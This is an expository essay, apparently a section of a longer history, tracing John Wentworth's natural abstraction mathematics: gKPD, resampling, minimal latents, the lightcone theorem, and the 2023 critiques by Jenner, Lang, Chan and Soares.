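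Approximate summaries are a more serious problem. Wentworth expected a system with a nearly sufficient statistic to have nearly exponential form, because the steps of the proof are smooth, but he did not prove this. The Cauchy distribution shows why a proof is needed. After many samples, the probabilities for its centre, θ, lie close to a normal curve, so the position and width of that curve capture almost everything the data reveal about θ. But taking more samples does not bring the distribution of each sample any closer to an exponential family. An exponential family can approximate it over the values of θ that remain plausible, but not over the whole range. Abstractions of real systems are nearly always approximate, so a result limited to exact summaries would have needed substantial further work even if everything else had gone well.

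### What the exponential form would have bought

Wentworth wanted gKPD to solve a storage problem. Jenner, Lang and Chan quote his example of a chair, in which the goal is to represent the distribution of many small patches of wood in one part of the chair given the patches in another. If there are 100 patches with ten possible states each, a full table has 10¹⁰⁰ entries. A feature that is a sum of local terms, each depending on one patch and two of its neighbours, needs only 100 tables of 1,000 entries, or 100,000 numbers. These features need to be stored only once, because only their multipliers change when the abstraction takes a different value.

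Exponential families can also be described in terms of entropy. Among all distributions that give the features certain average values, the one with the highest entropy has exponential form. Suppose all we know about a die is that its rolls average 4.5, rather than a fair die's 3.5. The highest-entropy distribution makes the probability of rolling k proportional to e^(0.371k), so the probabilities range from 5.4% for a one to 34.7% for a six. The single multiplier 0.371 determines all six probabilities. Physicists describe a gas in contact with its surroundings the same way, with energy as the feature and a multiplier fixed by the temperature.

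Wentworth conjectured that most abstractions work like temperature. In *Maxent and Abstractions*, published in May 2022 (*maxent* is short for maximum entropy), he wrote the conjecture for a Bayes net with low-level variables X_L and high-level variables X_H:

P(X_L|X_H) = (1/Z) · P(X_L) · exp[λ(X_H)ᵀ Σᵢ fᵢ(Xᵢ, X_pa(i))].

Here X_pa(i) are the parents of Xᵢ. The features fᵢ are local, and the high-level variables matter only through the multipliers λ. When a reader asked what this would achieve if true, Wentworth replied that the main immediate gain was to make abstractions much easier to compute and to compute with. In February 2022 he had estimated that gKPD and his new work on resampling would together reduce the computing time to roughly the cube of the number of variables, which was still too slow for the large models he wanted to test.

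### Two arguments and a missing proof

*Maxent and Abstractions* contains two arguments for the conjecture, and Wentworth presented both as partial.

One argument for the exponential form starts from the telephone theorem. As information about X passes outward through layers M₁, M₂, …, the forecast of X from layer n+1 is a mixture of forecasts from layer n. Mixing cannot lower entropy on average, and it leaves some averages unchanged because the layers conserve them. One would then expect the forecast to drift toward the highest entropy that the conserved averages allow, which gives the exponential form. Wentworth called the argument hand-wavy, though he had checked the result by computer on small systems. His main objection was that the telephone theorem tracks information along only one dimension, so the argument cannot show that the features are sums of local terms.

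Another weakness in the argument follows from the telephone theorem. In the limit, the forecasts from neighbouring layers agree completely, so the layers conserve the average of every function of X, and these averages together determine the whole distribution. The maximum-entropy description is then correct, but it may need as many features as X has possible values, in which case it saves no storage.

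The other argument used gKPD and relied on the resampling formalism, in which the abstraction is whatever information survives repeated redrawing of the variables. Let X₀ be the system before resampling and X_∞ the system after a very long run. Wentworth proposed treating X₀ as an unknown parameter and X_∞ as data about it.

| Role in gKPD | What Wentworth put there | What he needed to show |
|---|---|---|
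| Data, X | X_∞, the resampled system | Given X₀, it is a product of local factors |
| Parameter, Θ | X₀, the original system | Nothing further |
| Sufficient statistic, G(X) | F(X_∞), the information that survives | It has far fewer dimensions than X |

If both requirements held, gKPD would imply the exponential form, apart from the exceptions and possibly an extra dimension to simplify the base term. For convenience, Wentworth assumed there were no exceptions. He also worried that resampling might pick out different abstractions from the telephone theorem. The two agree in the limit of perfect conservation and infinite distance, but he did not know whether they agree under realistic approximations.

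By the end of 2022 he thought he had done better. In his yearly update, *The Plan* (2022), he announced a "satisfying proof of the maxent form" for Bayes nets and wrote that every week or two he had an interesting new idea for using it. He intended to publish the proof as a paper and then implement the algorithms it implied. But he had also hoped to have efficient algorithms for simulated environments by the middle of the year, and this "basically didn't happen". He had tried and failed to calculate abstractions in the Game of Life, a simple grid-based simulation, though he had successfully calculated local abstractions in an image-generating network. He wrote that theory getting ahead of practice can be a sign that the theory has lost touch with reality, but he was not yet very worried.

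Three or four months later, Jenner, Lang and Chan reported that the proof was wrong. Wentworth had told them this privately and said he had no other evidence for the claim as stated. He now gave an 80% chance that the claim itself was false.

This did not affect the validity of gKPD, which is a theorem about networks with a small sufficient statistic. Lang's proof of it does not mention abstractions. But Wentworth had lost his reason to think that the theorem applies to abstractions. In *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*, an appendix to the review, the reviewers suggested that readers might give gKPD low priority because its relevance to abstraction had become unclear.

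### The step that failed

The reviewers traced the problem to the first requirement in the table, that the resampled system is a product of local factors given X₀. Wentworth had sketched a proof of this in February 2022, warning that his proofs probably contained subtle errors, though he expected a mathematician could patch them. He argued that after a long run, redrawing a variable no longer changes the distribution given X₀. Since each redraw uses only the variable's neighbours, each variable in the final state should depend on the others only through its neighbours, given X₀. He then used a standard result, the Hammersley-Clifford theorem, to turn this into a product of local factors.

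The Hammersley-Clifford theorem requires every combination of values to have positive probability. But in a finite system of discrete variables that meets this condition, a long enough run of resampling erases all information about the starting state, leaving nothing to serve as an abstraction. A finite discrete system can preserve information forever only if some combinations are impossible, and then the theorem does not apply. Wentworth had infinite systems in mind, which can preserve information without impossible combinations, but he had deliberately left the treatment of the limits to someone else.

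A row of five clocks shows that the conclusion can fail too. The middle clock has a 12-hour dial, and the two on each side of it have 24-hour dials. Neighbouring clocks must agree to within an hour, ignoring the difference between morning and afternoon when one of them is the middle clock. All arrangements that follow this rule are equally likely. If the middle clock shows three, the pair on the left may be near 3:00 or near 15:00, and so may the pair on the right. Knowing which it is for one pair does not help with the other, because only neighbours interact and the middle clock separates the two sides.

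We now redraw the clocks one at a time, over and over. A 24-hour clock cannot jump by twelve hours, because the 24-hour clock next to it holds it in place. But the whole row can drift around the dial together, so after a long time the left-hand pair is as likely to be near 15:00 as near 3:00. If the two pairs roughly agreed at the start, they always will, and if they were about twelve hours apart, they will stay that way. Someone who knows the starting state, and sees three on the middle clock and 15:00 on the left, can therefore tell where the right-hand pair is. The two sides now depend on each other even when the middle clock is known, which is impossible if the distribution is a product of factors that link only neighbours.

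The surviving information in this example is a single bit, so its size is not the problem. Adding thousands of 24-hour clocks at both ends or letting the hands move continuously makes no difference. Exceptional factors do not help, because they also link only neighbours. With the multipliers fixed, the form Wentworth proposed in *Maxent and Abstractions* is a product of local factors, so it is false for the clocks, not just unproved. The example is contrived and depends on a system that can travel around a loop. It rules out a theorem for all sparse networks but does not show how often ordinary physical systems fail in this way.

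The same post contained a simpler warning sign. Wentworth's formula for the resampled system assigns zero probability to any state in which the conserved information differs from its starting value. The exponential form, with finite multipliers, assigns a positive probability to every state that was possible to begin with. Physics has the same mismatch between an isolated gas, which has exactly one total energy, and a gas in contact with its surroundings, whose energy fluctuates around a fixed average. The two descriptions usually give almost the same predictions for a small part of a large system, but they are different distributions over the entire system. This suggests that an exponential form might still hold approximately for parts of a system, which is a weaker claim than the one Wentworth had tried to prove.

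### A weaker version

Wentworth tried something along these lines in May 2023. He had just proved that regions of a network that are far enough apart are exactly independent given the starting state of a resampling process (the lightcone theorem). He wrote that he no longer thought the form he had hoped for a year earlier would work, but that a less elegant one might.

The new sketch swaps the roles in the table, treating the starting state as the data and the final state as the parameter. This is possible because resampling run backwards is still resampling, so distant regions of the starting state are also independent given the final state. The independence that gKPD requires now comes from a proved theorem, and the broken factorization step is no longer needed. If a summary of the starting state has at most half as many dimensions as there are variables, gKPD would then imply that it is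 equivalent to a sum of features, one for each region, plus a limited number of exceptions.

This works only if one pretends that the separated regions cover the whole system. Wentworth called this extremely sketchy and compared it to physicists waving their hands very hard. Cubes in ordinary space with sides ten times as long as the gaps between them fill only about 75% of the volume. With sides fifty times as long as the gaps, they fill about 94%. But each feature is now a function of an entire region, so larger regions mean larger tables, and the reason for wanting the exponential form was to avoid large tables. Wentworth was still working out how far the approximation could go and what it would be good for. By the end of the year he had turned to natural latents, whose two defining conditions do not require the distribution to have any particular form.

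## Why did redundancy replace distance?

The telephone theorem gives a summary only after someone has picked a sequence of Markov blankets, and different sequences give different summaries. For a buried stone tablet, one sequence is made of snapshots of the tablet and its surroundings at successive times, and the inscription survives along it. Another is made of successive layers of soil around the tablet, where the inscription leaves no trace beyond a few centimetres, though the tablet's temperature may carry further. *The Telephone Theorem* has no rule for choosing between such summaries or combining them, yet people seem to have a single concept of the tablet.

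The theorem also applies only in an infinite limit. Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan illustrated this in 2023 with a spinning gear. Its rotation speed matters to someone standing a few feet away, but noise has erased it by the time it reaches another galaxy, so a definition based on what survives at infinite distance would leave it out of the summary. The same happens with distance in time, since nobody could recover the gear's speed at the heat death of the universe. The careless clerks example shows the problem on a small scale. The third record in the line is right 76% of the time, which is useful, but in the limit the records carry no information about the coin.

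In February 2022, Wentworth dealt with the choice of blankets by defining abstractions through redundancy. The infinite limit was harder to deal with, and he conceded to the reviewers that extending his results to finite systems had been more difficult than he expected.

### Redrawing one variable at a time

You can learn what pencils are made of by examining almost any pencil, and then apply the answer to all the others. Wentworth thought a good abstraction was marked by information that can be learned in many places and used in many places. The rotation speed of a gear has the same property, because every patch of metal in the gear turns at that speed.

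To express this mathematically, he asked what one could still work out after discarding part of the system. For example, suppose the system's variables are the genomes of a thousand people.

1. Start with one value for every variable, sampled from their joint distribution. Call this complete state X₀. (The subscript counts redraws here, not variables.)
2. Pick a variable at random, delete its value, and draw a new value from its distribution given the current values of all the others. Where all the other genomes have the same letter, the new genome almost certainly has it too. Where 10% of them have a mutation, the new genome has it with a probability of about 10%.
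3. Repeat this for a very long time, and call the final state X_∞.
4. Count as redundant whatever X_∞ still reveals about X₀. The amount is I(X₀;X_∞), and the function F(X₀) = P(X_∞|X₀) captures all of it.

The process soon erases which individuals had the mutation but preserves the sequence that everyone shares. Statisticians call this process Gibbs sampling and use it to draw samples from complicated distributions. They want it to lose information about its starting state quickly, whereas Wentworth was interested in the information it loses slowly or never.

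His simplest example has two variables, a coin toss and a written record of it, each redrawn in turn based on the other. If the record is always right, the original result survives forever. If the record is sometimes wrong, the original result is eventually lost, as it was with the line of careless clerks.

With many variables, information can last much longer, even if it isn't exact. Suppose n people measure a stick, each with an independent normal error of standard deviation σ, and nothing else is known about its length. Redrawing the length given the measurements puts it about σ/√n from their average. Redrawing all the measurements given the new length then puts their average about σ/√n from that length. After T rounds, the average has typically drifted by σ√(2T/n).

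| Measurements | Drift after 1 round | After 100 rounds | After 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.14σ | 1.4σ | 14σ |
| 10,000 | 0.014σ | 0.14σ | 1.4σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0014σ | 0.014σ | 0.14σ |

The process destroys all information about the stick if the number of rounds goes to infinity first, but preserves its length perfectly if the number of measurements does. Wentworth knew that the order matters, and in practice he wanted information that lasts a long time. But the definition doesn't specify how long, so the infinite limit was still a problem, now in the number of redraws instead of the number of layers.

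The gear shows how weak this form of redundancy is. Wentworth was optimistic when he wrote that each patch of about a hundred atoms would give a reasonably precise estimate of its rotation. At room temperature an iron atom jiggles at about 200 metres per second in any given direction, so an average over a hundred atoms is off by about 20 metres per second, more than the rim speed of many gears. A cube of iron a thousandth of a millimetre wide has around 85 billion atoms, so the error is below a millimetre per second. The 2022 definition works with either size, because each patch is redrawn using all the others together. Wentworth and Lorell now require that an observer can recover the latent from each observable alone, so the size of the patches matters.

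### One summary for every sequence of blankets

Wentworth preferred redundancy because F contains the telephone summaries for all sequences of blankets at once. Suppose two neighbouring layers, M_n and M_{n+1}, have no variables in common, and some quantity always has the same value in both. Redrawing a variable in M_n doesn't change M_{n+1}, so the quantity keeps its old value there. The redraw can produce only states that are possible under the original distribution, and the two layers agree in all of those, so the quantity keeps its old value in M_n too. The same argument applies to redrawing a variable in M_{n+1}, and redrawing a variable outside both layers changes neither. The quantity therefore survives any number of redraws. Since this holds for every sequence of blankets, nobody has to choose one. For the tablet, F includes both the inscription and the temperature, provided each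 survives along some sequence.

This argument is a proof when the layers match exactly, but in the string example the averages of successive layers only get closer and never match. Jenner, Lang and Chan sketched an argument for that case. Each variable belongs to at most one layer, so finitely many redraws can affect only finitely many layers, and the limit of an infinite sequence does not depend on any finite number of its terms. However, F concerns the state after infinitely many redraws, by which time every layer may have changed. To close the gap, someone would have to specify how the size of the system and the number of redraws grow together. The reviewers did not formalize the argument and said they could not be sure that a proof exists.

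Wentworth also made a stronger claim, that distant variables are independent given F. For any infinite sequence of nested blankets that do not overlap, he wrote, I(M₁;M_n|F) goes to zero. In the gear, if only rotation survives resampling, then the rattling of atoms in one part is independent of the rattling far away, given the rotation speed. His proof applied the telephone argument to the resampled system, which required the same factorization step that invalidated his derivation of exponential families, so this proof failed too. The row of clocks does not disprove the conclusion, because the hour of slack at each link adds up, and clocks at opposite ends of a long row are practically unrelated anyway.

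In the same post, Wentworth argued that when different intuitive accounts of an idea are nearly equivalent, this is strong evidence of being on the right track. His own history of the result weakens this argument, because two definitions tend to agree if one grew out of the other. He first noticed that the telephone theorem required redundancy, then worked out the resampling process, and only afterwards arrived at the intuition about learning from many places.

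Defining abstractions by redundancy also counted information that few people would call an abstraction. If a system consists of a thousand unrelated random numbers, each written down twice, resampling one variable at a time preserves all thousand numbers. Resampling several variables at once removes such pairs, but someone must then choose how many variables to resample.

A reader of the post asked why Wentworth did not define abstractions as the ingredients of good generative models, which can produce realistic new data and can be judged by how well they predict the next situation. Wentworth replied that he was describing the world from a God's-eye view, and that finding good models compatible with a set of abstractions was the inverse problem. He wanted clean mathematics for the God's-eye description before he turned to the inverse problem.

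### The smallest latent that explains the data

By December 2022 he was starting from the agent, which he assumed to be a Bayesian learner that has seen enough data to know the distribution of the observables but can choose the latents in its model. If the observables X₁, …, Xₙ are individual trees, the latent is the general concept of a tree. With the right concept, the learner finds out nothing more about one tree by looking at another.

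That requirement leaves too many options. The latent could be the complete list of facts about every tree, which certainly makes the trees independent but explains nothing. Wentworth therefore looked for the least informative latent that does the job, Λ*, and defined it by two conditions:

- The observables are independent given Λ*: P(X₁, …, Xₙ|Λ*) = P(X₁|Λ*) × … × P(Xₙ|Λ*).
- If any other latent Λ also makes the observables independent, then Λ* → Λ → X is a Markov chain. Anyone who knows Λ has all the information about the observables that Λ* could provide.

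He also excluded irrelevant extras, such as the result of an unrelated coin toss.

The first condition is mediation, under an earlier name. Redundancy does not appear in the definition, but a form of it follows from the second condition:

1. Choose any observable, Xᵢ, and let Λ be all the others. Given Λ, every observable except Xᵢ is already known, so the observables are trivially independent.
2. By the second condition, Λ* → Λ → X is then a Markov chain. The other observables therefore contain everything that Λ* has to offer about Xᵢ.
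3. Delete Xᵢ and redraw it given the others. By step 2, the true Xᵢ had no connection with Λ* beyond what the others already supply. The new value has exactly the same relationship to Λ* as the old one.
4. The same reasoning applies to the next redraw, and to the one after that. However many times one redraws the variables, the system reveals as much about Λ* as it did at the start.

So the minimal latent contains only information that survives resampling. Here Wentworth assumed mediation and minimality and derived redundancy. The later natural latent theorems instead assume mediation and redundancy and derive minimality. The substitution in step 1 is still in use. In late 2023, Wentworth and Lorell used it to show that any minimal latent satisfies both conditions for a natural latent.

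The definition's weakness is that a minimal latent often doesn't exist. There is none, for example, for the two careless clerks who independently record the same coin toss. All the information in Λ* would have to be readable from each record alone. But every combination of the two records is possible, so no fact can be read with certainty from each one, and Λ* must be empty. An empty latent fails the first condition, because the records are related. The coin itself meets that condition but isn't minimal, because the first record also meets it and doesn't determine how the coin landed.

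Wentworth saw that a minimal latent exists only if the observables are independent given the perfectly redundant information, and he concluded that his conditions were probably not quite right. Another reason to relax them was that two oaks have more in common than an oak and a pine, so they are not independent given only the general facts about trees. For systems with infinitely many observables, he proposed that any finite group of them should be nearly independent of all but finitely many of the others, given the latent. One can then delete any finite group in step 1, so a fact recorded in only two places no longer counts.

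In the dialogue *Trying to understand John Wentworth's research agenda* (2023), Wentworth's interviewer imagined carving a social security number into two oak trees. If we throw out only one oak at a time, the number can always be read from the remaining trees, so it seems to belong to the concept of an oak. Wentworth answered that we usually want a stronger requirement, under which information must survive throwing out more than one oak. He added that a number carved into enough of all the oaks that ever exist would become part of the concept, so on this view people can change which concepts are natural by changing the world.

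For systems in which each variable interacts directly with only a few others, Wentworth argued that the relaxed latent exists and coincides with the information that survives resampling. The argument again used the claim that distant variables become independent given that information. He expected the equivalence to hold without that restriction too, but he had no proof and invited others to find one. He still described the agreement among information at a distance, redundancy and minimal latents as one of his main pieces of mathematical evidence. That evidence then consisted of a few solid steps joined by arguments about infinite systems that nobody had made rigorous.

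### Exact independence at a finite distance

In May 2023 Wentworth tried to remove the infinite limits. He had found that adding error terms to the old arguments gave relatively weak results. *The Lightcone Theorem* instead uses the *starting state* of a resampling process as the latent.

The theorem applies to any network of variables with local connections. Two variables are neighbours if one depends directly on the other or if a third variable depends directly on both. The distance between two variables is the number of links between neighbours on the shortest path connecting them. The resampling process begins in equilibrium, meaning that its starting state X₀ has the same distribution as the original system. At each step, the process redraws a set of variables, no two of them neighbours, given the values of their neighbours. After T steps it reaches the final state X, which also has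 that distribution.

The theorem states that if the regions R₁, …, R_m are all at least 2T apart, they are exactly independent given the starting state:

P(X_R₁, …, X_Rₘ|X₀) = P(X_R₁|X₀) × … × P(X_Rₘ|X₀).

Wentworth's proof compares the process with an altered version of it:

1. Pick a region R and find all the variables at distance exactly T from it. They form a ring around R, and the ring is a Markov blanket.
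2. In the altered process, never redraw the ring. Anyone who knows X₀ then knows the ring's values at every step. Nothing can pass through it, so the inside and the outside evolve independently.
3. Freezing the ring does affect other variables, but the effect spreads by at most one neighbour per step. In T steps it cannot get as far inward as R or as far outward as the variables at distance 2T.
4. The starting state, the final state of R and the final state of everything at least 2T away therefore have the same joint distribution in both processes. Since R and the distant variables are independent given X₀ in the altered process, they are independent in the real one.
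5. Repeat the argument to split the distant variables into further regions.

The name comes from physics, where an event's light cone is the part of space and time that a signal from it could reach.

A commenter suggested a much shorter proof, and Wentworth agreed that it would probably work. Influence travels at most one step per redraw, so two regions 2T apart have no time to affect each other or to pick up the same disturbance from between them. To make this precise, each redraw can be treated as a calculation from the neighbours' values and a fresh random number. The final state of a region then depends on X₀ and on random numbers used less than T steps away. Regions at least 2T apart use separate random numbers, so they have only X₀ in common.

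Wentworth was surprised that the result was exact. He wrote that a year earlier he would have guessed that something like it held approximately for large T, but "no way" exactly for finite T. His surprise is understandable, since in the previous two years of theorems exact statements had appeared only at infinity. The earlier latents had to be what remained after all the noise had acted. By contrast, the starting state still contains every detail, so it can account for every correlation between distant regions.

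The theorem is therefore less informative than it sounds. With T = 0, the final state is the starting state, and the theorem shows only that a complete copy of the system leaves nothing more to learn about it. As T grows, the final state depends less on the details of X₀, so it is possible to discard more of them, but the theorem guarantees independence only at greater distances. Choosing T is like choosing a scale, and the theorem doesn't single out any value.

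### Is it obvious, and where are the boundaries?

Another commenter thought the result was obvious from its statement and wondered what they had missed. Wentworth agreed it was "pretty obvious once you see it" and said the hard part had been knowing what to look for. More seriously, the commenter said that abstractions are interesting because they let one ignore much information that *could have* mattered, whereas the theorem seemed to let one ignore only information that never could. Wentworth replied that the process itself erases much of the information in X₀ on the way to the final state, and that this was the information he wanted to discard.

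But resampling in general causes that erasure, so the commenter asked what the new theorem added. Wentworth compared the theorem to recovering a die's bias from only the joint distribution of its rolls. The lightcone theorem provides the same kind of latent for a network, with distant regions in place of rolls. The commenter accepted this explanation but still could not see why the theorem should be called a foundation, and thought it looked more like a nice concrete example on which to try out other techniques.

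I think the doubt was justified because a foundation should determine what an abstraction is, but under the theorem that depends on the method used to shrink X₀.

A different reader objected that the theorem groups variables by raw distance and ignores the structure of the environment. One can draw the regions anywhere, even through the middle of a tree, as long as they are far enough apart. If the abstractions depended on where one drew the regions, different minds would have no reason to agree on them. Wentworth hoped that different choices would lead to nearly the same latent, at least for large enough T. He described the latent as "the whole bag of abstractions (at a certain scale), unfactored". A landscape would have one latent for all its trees, cars and weather, with nothing to separate one concept from another. He said he had a separate account of how to divide the bag, but the post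 did not include it.

The objection resembles the one against the telephone theorem, but concerns regions instead of blankets. Wentworth has a better answer here because the latent comes from X₀, which exists before anyone draws a region. The regions matter only for checking independence and for the approximations he wanted to use. His claim that those approximations would agree was a hope, unsupported by any theorem.

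### Shrinking the starting state

Two problems remained, approximation and efficient representation. Wentworth could state the smallest exact summary of the starting state X₀, which is the function that assigns ln P(X = x|X₀) to each possible final state x. This summary keeps every detail of X₀ that changes any final probability, even by a billionth. Like the forecasts in the 2020 definition, it may therefore be nearly as complicated as the system itself.

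To find a smaller, approximate summary, Wentworth considered ranking the patterns in X₀ by how slowly they fade. The coin and its unreliable record have only one pattern, and each redraw weakens it to 80% of its previous strength. The measured stick shows why some patterns deserve to count as abstractions. Suppose that the stick's length was itself uncertain beforehand by about σ. After each round of redraws, half of any deviation from the expected length remains if there is a single measurement, and 99.99% remains if there are 10,000. The errors of individual measurements vanish as soon as one redraws them. An eigendecomposition of the transition matrix, the table of probabilities for moving from one state to another, ranks the patterns of a whole system in this way. One could keep the patterns that retain nearly all their strength in each round and drop the rest.

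A small error in probability can be a large error in information, because if the approximation gives a state a probability near zero, the logarithm of that probability is very large in magnitude. Wentworth tried decomposing the logarithms of the transition probabilities instead. This worked better with information but made it harder to combine steps, and he and Lorell had not yet proved the theorems that would justify it. His other idea was to divide the system into large regions and apply gKPD, but he would still have to account for the gaps between regions.

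Wentworth had posed the post's subtitle as a question, "A Better Foundation For Natural Abstraction?", and he did not rely on the theorem as that foundation for long. In the grant dialogue later in 2023, he summarized "our core result from the past few months" without using the theorem. That result concerned two models that make the same predictions, and a latent variable. Chunks of the observables are independent given the latent, and one can still estimate the latent precisely after dropping any one chunk. By the end of the year, Wentworth and Lorell had published the mathematics of natural latents. They wrote that the new framework "handles approximation well, which was a major piece missing previously".

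The lightcone theorem remains true, but the new conditions don't require a network, a number of steps or an infinite limit. They apply to two chunks of gas an ordinary distance apart, with a measurable error in each condition. Wentworth and Lorell still used resampling, but they now redrew the latent given the observables, a method that reappears in their 2025 proofs. Their chunks of gas are still some distance apart, because that makes them nearly independent given temperature and pressure. But distance was now a reason a system might meet the definition rather than part of the definition.

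## What did outside reviewers find in 2023?

By early 2023 Wentworth had been publishing this mathematics for three years, but nobody had written out full proofs of the telephone theorem or gKPD. Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan did so in a review, which is the source of many of the corrections above. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on alignment theory, published a shorter and harsher review soon afterwards. Wentworth accepted much of both reviews.

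For the longer review, Jenner broke the natural abstraction hypothesis into nine claims so that readers could see which ones a theorem supported. The three reviewers checked their understanding with Wentworth in person and sent him a draft before the review appeared on 16 March 2023.

Many of the nine claims had no theorem behind them. None of the results showed that different minds learn the same abstractions, or that abstractions are discrete, so that "tree" is one item on a list rather than a point on a continuum. Wentworth also conceded that nothing proved the summaries were small. The reviewers thought that intuition and everyday examples gave substantial evidence for many of the claims, but they advised readers not to count the theorems as much evidence. They were glad that someone was working on abstraction, but doubted that a theory of it would speed up alignment research in general.

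### Only finitely many windows

Soares had studied the work in 2022, partly by questioning Wentworth during a trip that airline problems extended to about 36 hours. He never finished his planned review and published his notes instead.

Soares shared Wentworth's hope and also started from a box of gas. A superintelligence would forecast a molecule's velocity no better than a human physicist unless it could simulate every collision exactly, so both need the concept of energy. Soares wanted to know how far one could relax the example's conditions and still get a theorem, because windows and trees are not conserved quantities in equilibrium.

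Wentworth offered him a version of the claim that distant variables are independent given F, the information that survives resampling. It says that in a system with infinitely many variables, for any quantity with finite entropy and any infinite sequence of distinct variables, what the remaining variables reveal about the quantity, given F, shrinks to zero as one drops more variables from the start of the sequence.

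Soares did not doubt this, and it is true. If some information can be read from F and the rest of the sequence no matter how many variables one drops, then no single redraw can change it, so F already contains it. The failed proof in the resampling post used a different argument. Soares objected that the theorem does not cover finite systems. He constructed an example in which the mutual information for an infinite system was not the limit of the values for finite ones, but left it out of the review.

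The measured stick behaves this way. If the initial uncertainty in the stick's length and the error in each measurement are both σ, any two measurements share about 0.21 bits. With finitely many measurements, whether ten or a million, no information is certain to survive redrawing, so F is empty and any two measurements still share 0.21 bits given F. With infinitely many, F contains the exact length, and the measurements share no information given F. Soares objected that there are only finitely many windows.

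He found a different gap in the use of gKPD. The theorem needs a small *summary* of the data, but Wentworth had argued that the *latent* is small and assumed that a small summary follows. The Cauchy distribution is a counterexample, since it has a single unknown centre but no small summary. Soares thought that assuming a small summary came close to assuming the conclusion, and that the real problem was to explain why such summaries exist so often. Wentworth agreed that this was "a great big gap in the current theorems" and said he had not been paying enough attention to it. His argument for exponential families had required both a local factorization and a small summary, and by the spring of 2023 both were in doubt.

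Soares's reaction was "a mix of hope, disappointment, and exasperation". He liked Wentworth's intuitions and was on balance enthusiastic about the direction. But he guessed that if the definition is weakened enough to count windows as a natural abstraction, there will be a great many natural abstractions, and which of them a mind uses will depend on its architecture, training and goals. If he is right, the hypothesis could be true without identifying which concepts an AI system has.

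### Information that nobody can read

Jenner, Lang and Chan also raised two objections that apply to every formalism up to that point, and both carry over to natural latents.

One of the reviewers' points is that information theory ignores how information is encoded. Their example is a one-way permutation, a function f that scrambles its input in a way that is easy to compute and reversible in principle, but infeasible to undo in practice. (Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but much of cryptography assumes something similar.) Since f(X) determines X, the mutual information between them is as large as it can be, but someone who has only f(X) knows almost nothing useful about X in practice.

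Suppose one agent's latent is Λ and another's is Λ′ = f(Λ). Then H(Λ|Λ′) = 0, which is the ideal result that researchers on the agenda hope to prove, yet nobody can translate the second agent's concept into the first's. The same problem can arise within the environment. If one chunk of a system stores a message and another stores the scrambled message, then the message satisfies both conditions for a natural latent exactly, but an observer who sees only the second chunk can't read it.

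This matters because the hope for alignment was that shared concepts would be recognisable and fairly easy to translate. The reviewers noted that information theory already has a version for observers with limited computing power. Much of the mathematics might carry over to it, but they thought it very plausible that the change would take significant work and alter the results.

Wentworth agreed completely and said representation had been his main project for the past month. The problem was still unsolved almost three years later. In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, he wrote that one can learn a lot from natural latents about what information a system must pass around, but much less about how to represent it. He listed the question of natural representations among the next bottlenecks.

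### Who chooses the variables?

The other objection is that every definition starts from a system that someone has already divided into variables, and a different division can give different abstractions. Resampling redraws one variable at a time, a minimal latent makes the variables independent, and the telephone theorem requires them to form a chain.

The reviewers' example has two particles on a line that are either both on the left or both on the right. Described by their positions, the particles share one bit of redundant information, the side they are on, because redrawing one position given the other keeps that particle on the same side. But physicists just as often describe such a pair by its centre of mass and the separation between the particles. If both particles sit at +1 or both at −1, each with a small independent normal error of the same size, the centre and the separation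 are exactly independent. Redrawing the centre given the separation can then move the pair to the other side, so the change of description alone removes the redundant bit.

Wentworth replied that physics determines how to divide the world into variables. Because influences travel locally, it makes sense to treat each small patch of space and time as a variable, but not to use variables that mix the states of five distant patches. An agent's senses wouldn't normally mix them that way either. One can still describe the inside of each patch in many ways, but relabelling a single variable doesn't change the information it carries about the others. For resampling, he added the condition that the process may redraw small groups of variables together.

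He has some support from physics. A physicist who commented on the review described the same difficulty in defining the branches of a quantum wavefunction. Several researchers working on that problem also rely on spatial locality to choose the variables.

Jenner was "tentatively skeptical", because a large number of particles can reasonably be described by their centre of mass and each particle's displacement from it, and that description is not local. For example, if the variables are patches of a stone, the stone's location is highly redundant because it can be worked out from almost any patch. If the variables are instead the centre of mass and the displacements, only the centre gives the location, which then no longer counts as an abstraction. Jenner also doubted that harmless local changes could be separated from harmful global ones, since many overlapping local changes add up to a global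 one. Allowing the process to redraw any finite group of variables might work in an infinite system, but Jenner wanted a theory that could handle finite systems.

Wentworth's answer is convincing for stones, because eyes receive light from patches of a stone's surface and never from its centre of mass. But this is an argument about physics and perception, and none of the formalisms includes it. It also doesn't cover some ordinary concepts, such as number. Another commenter asked where "three" is in a room with a rug, a sweater and a bottle of water on the floor. You can't tell from any one object that there are three, so the number is not redundant in the way a gear's rotation is. Whole groups of objects could be treated as the variables, but someone would have to choose the groups.

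Wentworth and Lorell (2025) settle the matter by assuming that, "crucially", the two agents can agree, or come to agree, on some way to break the data into separate observables. They usually picture these as separated in space or time, but the theorems don't require it. Given this assumption, the objection doesn't apply to the theorems, but anyone who applies them to two real minds has to show that both divide the world in the same way.

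### When to be precise

Much of the disagreement between Wentworth and his reviewers was about when to write a proof. Wentworth's rule was to add formality only when it is the *right* formality. He knew that the infinite limits were a stopgap and didn't yet know how to handle finite approximations, so he wrote sketches at the level of precision he expected to last. He thought academia pushes researchers to make their work defensible even when that gets in the way of finding the truth, for example by adding arbitrary assumptions just to complete a proof. In his view, defensible proofs could wait until he had all the pieces.

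The reviewers answered that precision helps to find the truth. A single counterexample disproves a precise claim, but a critic of a vague one has to refute every version that a reader might have in mind. Informal statements also let readers mistake conjectures for theorems. Wentworth had hoped that a mathematician would tidy up the resampling argument, but none had.

Soares had seen that a vague claim can leave the critic with much of the work of making it precise. Wentworth had argued that markets are a better model of intelligence than single agents, partly because they are willing to pass up certain gains. Soares pressed until he had a case small enough to check. Alice vetoes a trade that would cost her $1 and gain Bob $3, and Bob then vetoes the reverse trade. Each has missed a net gain of $2, but two capable traders would accept both offers or settle up privately. Soares had failed several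 times to make the point in more abstract terms, but Wentworth seemed to change his mind on the spot when he heard this example. Soares never managed to reduce the natural abstraction claims to such a small case.

Soares also rejected one defence of the informal style. Wentworth had said he was aiming for the virtues of a physicist, who uses equations that work and leaves the rigour to others. Soares replied that physicists do this with equations that work for finite systems and go wrong at infinity, whereas Wentworth's theorem worked at infinity and went wrong for finite systems.

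There is some evidence for both sides. Lang's proof of gKPD took careful work, and by the time he published it, the theorem's relevance to abstraction was in doubt, which is the kind of waste Wentworth wanted to avoid. But Wentworth had to withdraw his proof of the exponential form within months of announcing it. Writing the definitions down exactly makes it clear what has failed, though it does not prevent such mistakes. A proof that Wentworth and Lorell announced in 2025 also had a fatal flaw.

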